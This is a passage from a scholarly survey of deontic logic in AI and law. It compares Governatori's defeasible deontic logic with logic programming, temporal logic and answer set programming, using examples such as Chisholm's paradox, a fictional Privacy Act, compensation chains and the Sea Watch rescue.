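Governatori argues against the logic programming view mainly in his commentaries on other people's papers. In the fifty-paper anniversary article by Bench-Capon and colleagues, he discusses Henning Herrestad's 1991 reply to the view, then common in the Imperial College group, that law is mostly definitional. Herrestad examined Marek Sergot's 1982 formalisation of Chisholm's example. The formalisation was consistent, but it lost the logical independence that the four sentences have in English. A program based on it would return an unlimited number of wrong answers to questions about what would have held if the facts had been different.

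An ordinary logical conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. If Jones stays at home, then "if Jones goes, he tells his neighbours" and "if Jones goes, he robs his neighbours" are both true. Kowalski and Satoh's framework has the same weakness, because once *go* is no longer possible, the second conditional is true in the only remaining outcome and so counts as obligatory. Asking the question before entering the fact that Jones stays at home avoids the wrong answer.

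Governatori concluded from Herrestad's paper that a non-deontic approach is unsuitable for norms, particularly norms that provide compensation for violations. He complained that several newer computational methods do not account for this.

Sergot, first author of the 1986 Nationality Act paper, took a more moderate position with Andrew Jones in 1992. Governatori reviews their argument in *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law* (Governatori, Bench-Capon and colleagues, 2022). Jones and Sergot accept that one can formalise many parts of the law without deontic operators. They propose two tests for when the operators are useful: whether it makes sense to speak of violating the provision, and whether a violation creates a new situation that the application needs to represent.

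Both conditions hold for overdue library books, yet Kowalski and Satoh represent the case without a deontic operator. Their rule is that anyone who keeps a book past its return date is liable to a fine, where "liable to a fine" is an ordinary predicate. Jones and Sergot had considered a similar shortcut, in which "ought *A*" is just a label that can be true together with "not *A*". They thought that whether this is enough should depend on the purpose of the application, but warned that the shortcut could hide difficult problems.

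Kowalski has since moved closer to explicit obligations. *Logical English for Legal Applications*, by Kowalski, Dávila and Calejo, describes a way of writing logic programs in readable English, with obligation and permission represented as predicates that apply to whole statements. Both sides can now express "it is obligatory that", but they still disagree about whether the logic needs special rules for it, such as Governatori's rule that a permission can defeat an obligation without creating a contrary obligation.

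Deontic logic has had limited practical use. Governatori and colleagues count nineteen articles since 1992 in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* that use some form of it. Only four discuss actual applications, and Governatori co-wrote three of those.

### The privacy example

Governatori's best-known argument that norms differ from other constraints is in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014), which he presented at ICAIL in 2015. In the paper, he criticises linear temporal logic, not logic programming. Linear temporal logic describes sequences of states, with operators such as G ("always from now on") and F ("now or at some later time"). Engineers use it to check software, and researchers had begun to use it to check whether agents and business processes comply with norms.

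The example is a fictional Privacy Act, modelled on Australian law:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. The destruction excuses the collection of the personal information, but the company never had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all agreed.

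Let *A* be collecting personal information, *B* destroying it, *C* having a court order and *D* collecting medical information. Governatori's formalisation in temporal logic is:

- ¬*C* → (¬*A* ⊗ *B*)
- *C* → F *A*
- G ¬*A* → G ¬*D*
- F *A* → F *D*

Here ⊗ is a temporal version of his compensation operator, and F stands in for permission. The company's conduct satisfies all four formulas. The first holds because *B* follows *A*, and the second because there is no court order. The third holds because *A* happens, which makes its "if" part false, and the fourth because *A* and *D* both happen. So the formalisation wrongly classifies the company as compliant.

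Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the fault lies in the translation. "Permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen", so one should not expect F to represent it. They gave three formulas of standard temporal logic that divide all possible sequences into fully compliant, weakly compliant and violating. A sequence is violating if it satisfies

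F(¬*C* ∧ (*D* ∨ (*A* ∧ ¬F *B*)))

In words, at some point there is no court order and the company either collects medical information or collects personal information and never destroys it. The company in the example collected medical information, so the formula gives the right answer. Alechina and colleagues objected that people often cited Governatori's paper as an argument against using temporal logic for norms in general.

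Governatori had already conceded part of this. He wrote that his example defeats only one formalisation, and that one could work out which sequences are legal and then write formulas to match. He considered this useless because a person would have to do the legal reasoning first. The reply is open to that objection, because the third section of the Act depends on a permission but the formula mentions only the court order. Someone has already worked out that the two amount to the same thing.

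In defeasible deontic logic one can follow the text more closely:

- r₁: ⇒ₒ ¬*A* ⊗ *B*
- r₂: *C* ⇒ₚ *A*, with r₂ > r₁
- r₃: ⇒ₒ ¬*D*
- r₄: P *A* ⇒ₚ *D*, with r₄ > r₃

Without a court order, r₂ does not apply, so there is no permission to collect personal information and r₄ does not apply either. Both prohibitions are in force, and the company has violated both but compensated only for the first. If Parliament later added another ground for collecting personal information, one new permission rule would be enough, whereas the temporal formulas would all need rewriting.

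A logic program can do much the same with an ordinary predicate, *permitted-A*, defined by the rule that it holds if *C* does, so the example does not show that logic programming needs a deontic operator. Governatori says in his 2022 commentary that neither his result nor Herrestad's is an impossibility result.

### Deontic logic in answer set programming

More recent work has brought the two traditions together through answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a program may have several solutions, called stable models or answer sets. Each is a set of statements that the rules fully support, and a constraint in the program excludes any set that violates it.

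In *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic*, Governatori (2024) wrote his logic as a meta-program, a program that takes other rules as its data, and measured its performance on a recent set of benchmarks. The idea goes back to a translation he and Michael Maher published in 1999. *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming*, which builds on that translation, explains that circular rules prevent an exact match with one of the standard semantics for logic programs. Defeasible logic can be changed to fit, but it then requires more computation.

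In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, the logic programmers Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) represent norms as constraints instead of using deontic operators. An obligation to do *p* eliminates every answer set that lacks *p*. If someone violates the obligation, the program drops the constraint. In Chisholm's example, this leaves two acceptable possibilities: Jones goes and tells, or he does neither. Adding the fact that he stays at home leaves only the second.

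Kowalski suggested treating prohibitions in legislation as constraints decades before Gupta and colleagues modelled deontic operators as constraints, though they believe they were the first to do so. Kowalski and Satoh also use "goal" and "integrity constraint" interchangeably.

Their treatment of permission is a more serious problem. They translate a permission to do *p* as a constraint that eliminates any answer set in which *p* is explicitly false. No answer set would then be acceptable for a licensed lender who is known not to lend, although people should be free not to use a permission.

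When a permission appears in the condition of a rule, they translate it as "*p* is not known to be false". Under this translation, the Privacy Act bans collecting medical information only if the company is known *not* to have collected personal information, so a company that has illegally collected personal information escapes the ban. Governatori obtained the same wrong answer in temporal logic for a similar reason, since neither translation distinguishes what is permitted from what happens.

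Their main test case is a borrowed car that the borrower must return, if possible by noon and with the battery as full as before. In one scenario, the borrower falls ill at 8:00 and returns the car at 14:00. The program accepts this and reports the missed deadline as an exception. If the borrower is late without an excuse, nothing supports the exception and the program has no answer set. This is enough to detect a breach, but not to work out what the borrower now owes. Governatori had said that the main difference between norms and other constraints is that violating a norm should not make the system inconsistent.

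Two other projects leave more room for violations. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) uses constraints that a solution may break for a penalty, which is close to Kowalski and Satoh's preference ordering. Cabalar and Moar developed deolingo, which extends answer set programming with explicit deontic operators and distinguishes explicit from implicit permissions, and dilemmas from contrary-to-duty obligations. Its underlying logic is by Pedro Cabalar, Agata Ciabattoni and Leendert van der Torre.

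### The cost of computation

The linear complexity of defeasible deontic logic is an advantage, but it applies to a restricted language. Conditions and conclusions are simple statements or their negations, and the rules contain no variables.

Input/output logic allows any propositional formula in a norm. Deciding whether a formula belongs to the simple-minded output is then coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as checking whether a formula is true in every possible case. No known method does this in polynomial time. The problem is at least this hard because, when there are no norms, the output consists of exactly the formulas that are always true. If norms are limited to simple statements and their negations, simple-minded output also takes only polynomial time. The difference in complexity between the two logics therefore comes largely from the formulas they allow.

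If a code contains *n* unrelated pairs of directly conflicting norms, it has 2ⁿ largest consistent subsets, so a method that computes constrained output by listing them all takes exponential time. In defeasible deontic logic, the two norms in each pair block each other.

Kowalski and Satoh give up guaranteed efficiency. One of their examples is colouring a map with as few colours as possible, and even deciding whether three colours are enough is NP-complete. They accept that an agent may have to settle for the best solution it has found so far.

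The lack of variables matters most when someone checks compliance for many people at once. The Nationality Act program needs one rule for birth in the country, however many people apply. A propositional system needs a separate copy of that rule for each person and date, and a rule relating two people needs up to a million copies for a population of a thousand. The computation is still linear, but in the size of this expanded set of rules.

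Propositional rules cannot do arithmetic either. In the car example, Gupta and colleagues treat the battery as returned in good order if it has lost less than 5 per cent of its charge. Their program calculates the loss from the two readings, but with a propositional theory, someone has to do the calculation first and enter the result as a fact.

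## Criticisms of expressiveness and semantics, and the replies

The lack of variables limits what the logic can handle in practice. Other criticisms concern what its formulas mean and which norms it can express. Governatori and his co-authors raised several of these themselves.

### Possible worlds

Standard deontic logic explains its formulas through ideal worlds, but defeasible deontic logic began with rules of proof. Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, introduced ⊗ on a "purely syntactic view" of deontic logic, in which the rules for combining norms fix the operator's meaning. For example, one can derive the single norm "if *A*, then *B* ⊗ *C*" from "if *A*, then *B*" and "if *A* and not *B*, then *C*". With only such rules, a reader can work out what a theory yields but has no independent way to check whether the results are right.

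In *Possible World Semantics for Defeasible Deontic Logic*, Governatori, Rotolo and Calardo (2012) acknowledged that a possible-world semantics for modal defeasible logics had "remained elusive", although other kinds of semantics existed. They set out to answer their own criticism by building a model from the theory itself.

Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Normative Explanations*, adapted the idea to neighbourhood semantics. In a neighbourhood model, each world has a list of propositions, and O *a* is true at a world if *a* is on that world's list. The list need not contain the consequences of its members, or their combinations. In the 2023 construction, a rule puts its conclusion on a world's list under two conditions:

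- The rule's premises hold at that world.
- Every rule for the opposite conclusion either has a premise missing at that world or loses to a stronger rule whose premises hold there.

These conditions restate the proof method as a description of a model, so the result gives the method little independent support. It does connect the logic to a well-studied family of modal logics.

The 2023 semantics also covers only part of the logic. It leaves out strict rules, defeaters and compensation chains, and it excludes theories whose rules or priorities form a loop. Anything provable from the norms counts as obligatory, and something is permitted if its opposite is not provable. This causes a problem in the paper's own example, a version of the Australian credit rules. The exception for licence holders is written as an ordinary rule with lending as its conclusion, so a licensed lender is *obliged*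 to lend.

Unresolved conflicts are also a problem. The worlds are made from a set of statements that is supposed to contain a statement exactly when the norms justify it, and its negation exactly when they do not. If *a* and ¬*a* block each other, the norms justify neither, so no set can meet both conditions.

Di Florio and colleagues chose a simple fragment because, they write, an argument-based semantics for the version with explicit deontic operators is "particularly hard" to build. Governatori had already noted in *A Deontic Argumentation Framework* (2018) that this kind of semantics had received little or no attention for the deontic variants.

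### Sequences for compensation chains

Compensation chains raise a separate difficulty for standard possible-world semantics, in which whatever is true in some acceptable world is permitted. Suppose a customer pays late and then pays the interest that compensates for it. This outcome is legally acceptable, so at least one acceptable world contains a late payment. Late payment would then be permitted, and there would be no violation to compensate for.

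Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues dealt with this in *Sequence Semantics for Norms and Obligations* (2016) by extending a semantics they had first presented in 2014. They give each world a second list, which contains ordered sequences of propositions. The formula *a* ⊗ *b* is true at a world if the sequence ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ is on this second list. Obligations still depend on the first list. If ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ is on the second list, *a* must be on the first, and if *a* is false at that world, *b* must be on the first too. Late payment does not become permitted, because obligations no longer depend on what happens in acceptable worlds.

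The 2016 paper treats strong permission in a similar way, with separate lists for permissions. It also has chains of permissions, in which *b* is permitted if *a* is forbidden. Governatori and colleagues proved soundness and completeness for a range of axiom systems, meaning that the provable formulas in each system are exactly those true in all models of the matching kind.

The paper expressly leaves out how to resolve conflicts, although this affects how chains should work. Suppose a code contains *a* ⊗ *b* and ¬*a* ⊗ *c*, the first norm prevails, and *a* is true. Then *c* is obligatory if one may move along a chain whenever its first element is false, but not if moving requires a violation, since nobody violates a norm that has been overridden. The proof conditions of defeasible deontic logic require a violation. The 2016 paper provides models for both options and leaves the choice open.

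Sequence semantics handles the compensation problem well but does not cover the whole logic. Neither it nor the 2023 semantics can fully represent the Australian credit rules, because those rules combine a chain with a permission that overrides it.

### Lang's reduction

Timo Lang of the Vienna University of Technology questioned how much the chains add. Lang, in *A Reduction in Violation Logic*, a paper for DEON 2020/2021, studies "violation logic", the modal logic with ⊗ that sequence semantics interprets. His example is a rule that forbids parking downtown at weekends and fines anyone who does. With *w* for "it is the weekend", *p* for parking downtown and *f* for paying a fine, the rule and its translation are:

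- *w* → (¬*p* ⊗ *f*)
- *w* → (O ¬*p* ∧ (*p* → O *f*))

Suppose someone parks downtown on a Saturday. In the first version, *w* yields the chain ¬*p* ⊗ *f*. Since ¬*p* is false, an axiom for chains yields O *f*. In the second version, *w* yields *p* → O *f*, which together with *p* yields O *f* by ordinary logic. A longer chain *a* ⊗ *b* ⊗ *c* becomes O *a* ∧ (¬*a* → O *b*) ∧ ((¬*a* ∧ ¬*b*) → O *c*).

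Lang proved that if chains appear in a formula only as assumptions, the formula is provable in violation logic exactly when its translation is provable in the underlying modal logic. Ordinary neighbourhood models, which are simpler than sequence models, are therefore enough for these formulas.

Deciding whether such a formula is valid is coNP-complete in Lang's basic system. The problem is in coNP because the translation is short and the underlying logic is in coNP, and it is coNP-hard because the fragment includes all of propositional logic. The 2016 paper had left decidability for future work, and Lang's result settles it for this fragment. The result is consistent with the linear complexity of defeasible deontic logic, whose language is more restricted.

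The theorem is about a monotonic logic, in which new information never removes a conclusion, and it does not carry over directly to the defeasible system. Translated in the same way, the credit rules would contain two separate norms, ⇒ₒ ¬*CreditActivity* and *CreditActivity* ⇒ₒ *2000CivilPenaltyUnits*. A licence defeats the first but not the second, so a licensed lender would owe the penalty. A drafter could fix this by making the second rule depend on the prohibition as well:

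O ¬*CreditActivity*, *CreditActivity* ⇒ₒ *2000CivilPenaltyUnits*

In this example the two rules then produce the same duties as the chain, so Lang's question still has some force in the defeasible setting, at least for someone who only wants to know which duties arise.

The best defence of ⊗ is that it also records what compensates for what, and therefore whether someone like the late-paying customer has complied. Lang's theorem does not cover compliance. But Governatori and colleagues made this argument before Lang's paper, so it was not a reply to him.

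The theorem also does not cover relations between chains. The chains *a* ⊗ ¬*a* and *a* ⊗ ¬*a* ⊗ *b* generate the same obligations, because *b* could become obligatory only if *a* and ¬*a* were both false, which is impossible. Yet the axioms Lang uses do not prove that the shorter chain implies the longer. Therefore, in this system no translation makes every chain equivalent to a formula without ⊗.

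This result partly favours Governatori, since ⊗ is then more than an abbreviation. But Lang points out that anyone who wants chains to have a meaning of their own must explain that meaning well enough to decide which axioms are right. He found many axiom systems in the literature, "with no optimal candidate singled out". In the 2006 system, for example, *a* ⊗ ¬*a* is always true, and Lang's reduction fails if one adds that principle. The 2016 paper had also left open which axioms suit which reading of the norms. Lang criticises Governatori and Rotolo's work by name, but in a friendly way, and he thanks Governatori for introducing him to the subject in a lecture in Vienna.

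### Norms that govern other norms

Many legal norms are about other norms. A constitution determines who may legislate, and a European directive requires member states to enact their own laws. King (2016) built a formal framework for such cases in *Governing Governance*, a doctoral thesis at Delft. One part checks whether lower-level regulations comply with higher-level ones, and another determines when a change to the rules is legally valid.

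Defeasible logic can represent norms about norms, so a general complaint that it cannot would be mistaken. Governatori had worked on repeal and annulment for years before *Deontic Meta-Rules* (Olivieri, Governatori and colleagues, 2022). That paper cites earlier variants of the logic that used rules about rules to describe legal change, and it adds obligations and permissions to such "meta-rules". It came six years after King's thesis, but its stated aims were to extend an earlier system that lacked deontic operators and to find efficient algorithms.

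In a meta-rule, a whole rule can be a condition or a conclusion. The duty to implement a directive has the form

*a* ⇒ₒ (*b* ⇒ₒ *c*)

which means that if *a* holds, it is obligatory to enact a norm making *c* obligatory whenever *b* holds. This is different from saying that it is obligatory that *c* is obligatory. The outer duty falls on a legislature and the inner one on whoever is subject to the new law. A meta-rule can also exclude a norm, as Article 27 of the Italian Constitution does by ruling out capital punishment.

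Rules can also be useful as conditions of other rules. Suppose a company treats information as confidential if disclosing it would harm the company. With an ordinary logical conditional, "if disclosed, then harmful" is true of anything that nobody discloses, so all undisclosed information would be confidential. A meta-rule avoids this because its condition is the rule itself, and non-disclosure alone does not establish that rule.

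Olivieri and colleagues allow only one level of nesting, so a meta-rule cannot contain another meta-rule. They argue that deeper nesting is relatively rare in applications and may make the computation too hard. The compromise is reasonable, but it excludes some real cases. King's main case study has three levels: the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the Data Retention Directive and national regulations. A Charter norm about what a directive may require states to enact would need a second level of nesting.

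### Ambiguity

When two norms conflict and neither prevails, defeasible deontic logic draws neither conclusion. It is less obvious what should happen to other conclusions that depend on them. Governatori and Rotolo (2023), in *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning*, illustrate the problem with a criminal trial in which two equally good pieces of evidence point in opposite directions:

- *evidence₁* ⇒ *responsible*
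- *evidence₂* ⇒ ¬*responsible*
- *responsible* ⇒ *guilty*, which overrides the presumption ⇒ ¬*guilty*
- ¬*guilty* ⇒ *compensation*, which overrides the default ⇒ ¬*compensation*

The last two rules are meant to compensate people who were wrongly accused. In standard defeasible logic, the two pieces of evidence block each other, so the rule for guilt does not apply. By the presumption of innocence, the accused is not guilty and therefore receives compensation. This is called ambiguity blocking, because the uncertainty does not spread beyond the original conflict.

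With ambiguity propagation, an argument whose premise is in doubt can still block others, so the rule for guilt prevents the conclusion that the accused is not guilty. Governatori and Rotolo want acquittal without compensation, which neither ambiguity blocking nor ambiguity propagation gives.

| Treatment of ambiguity | Not guilty | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking throughout | yes | yes |
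| Propagation throughout | no | no |
| Blocking for guilt, propagation for compensation | yes | no |

They solve this by labelling each premise of a rule with the method required to prove it, either blocking or the stricter propagating method. They compare blocking to proof on the preponderance of evidence and propagation to proof beyond reasonable doubt. Both methods, and ways of combining them, already existed for defeasible logic without obligations. In the 2023 paper, they extend this work to the deontic version, filling a gap they had identified themselves.

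### Weak permission

The deontic version of the problem concerns weak permission. An unresolved conflict leaves both *a* and ¬*a* weakly permitted. Governatori and Mullins defended this result, but it causes difficulty when a punishment depends on one of the permissions.

Governatori and Rotolo take their example from the *Sea Watch 3*, a rescue ship that entered the port of Lampedusa in 2019 despite an Italian ban. If the law of the sea requires the rescue, the ban forbids it, and neither prevails, then both rescuing and not rescuing are weakly permitted. (In the real case, a judge held that international law prevailed.) If another rule makes it an offence for an official to force a ship to carry out a rescue that it may refuse, an official who does so commits an offence because of a permission that exists only because the law is unclear.

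In criminal law, whatever is not prohibited is permitted, which supports weak permission, but doubts should be resolved in favour of the accused. Governatori and Rotolo therefore reject a weak permission if it is critical to deriving a punishment, and accept it otherwise. This is a substantial and legally sensible change to the earlier account. The labels let a drafter express this distinction, but the drafter still has to identify which permissions could lead to punishment.

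Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, uses the issue to criticise rival approaches. He writes a conflict as two logic programming rules: *a* is obligatory unless ¬*a* is shown to be obligatory, and ¬*a* is obligatory unless *a* is shown to be obligatory. These rules have two stable models, one for each obligation. In the first, *a* is weakly permitted and ¬*a* is not, and in the second the reverse holds. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what holds in both models, so derives neither permission.

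The well-founded semantics, which has a third truth value for undefined statements, does no better. It leaves both obligations undefined, so both weak permissions are undefined too. Governatori reports the same result for the corresponding semantics of formal argumentation.

The theorem shows a real difference from defeasible deontic logic, where one can refute both obligations and use that as a premise. Whether the difference is a fault depends on whether a conflict *should* create permissions, which the paper's own example does not settle. Suppose a ship permitted not to assist must alert the authorities and keep clear. A *Sea Watch* crew that alerts the authorities but stays to help has broken the law if the conflict creates a weak permission, but has done nothing wrong if it does not. Someone who prefers the second answer could count the theorem in favour of the rival semantics.

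A logic program can still compute defeasible deontic logic. The theorem applies to conflicts written directly as program rules, whereas Governatori's answer set implementation treats the norms as data.

### Norms and propositions about norms

A more philosophical objection is that conflicts between norms do not require a new logic. It relies on a distinction that the Argentine philosopher Carlos Alchourrón drew in 1969 between a norm, such as "keep out", and a proposition about norms, such as "the park's rules require people to keep out". If the rules also require people to enter, both propositions about the rules are true and do not contradict each other. One can then keep standard deontic logic for consistent sets of norms and describe the inconsistent ones. The objection applies to any logic that changes the rules of inference to handle conflicts.

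Governatori and his co-authors accept much of the distinction. Their 2016 semantics keeps norms and obligations on separate lists, and in that paper they name Alchourrón among their inspirations. *Deontic Meta-Rules* likewise treats obligations as the effects of applying norms.

Governatori and Rotolo's work on ambiguity suggests why description is not enough. A lawyer can describe two conflicting norms accurately and still not know whether a third norm that depends on them applies, or what sanction is due for ignoring it. A court needs a method for getting from the norms to the duties. This is a good answer, although Governatori and Rotolo were writing about ambiguity, not Alchourrón's distinction.

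A defender of standard deontic logic could reply that defeasible reasoning can be added on top of it, for example by selecting consistent subsets of the norms, as constrained input/output logic does. Both sides would then agree that lawyers need defeasible reasoning, but disagree about whether it belongs in the logic itself or in an addition to it.

The definition of weak permission can affect which actions count as permitted. If it means that the code contains no norm against an action, the *Sea Watch* crew had no weak permission either to rescue or to refuse, because the code contained a norm against each. If it means that no prohibition can be derived after weighing the norms against each other, the crew had both permissions.
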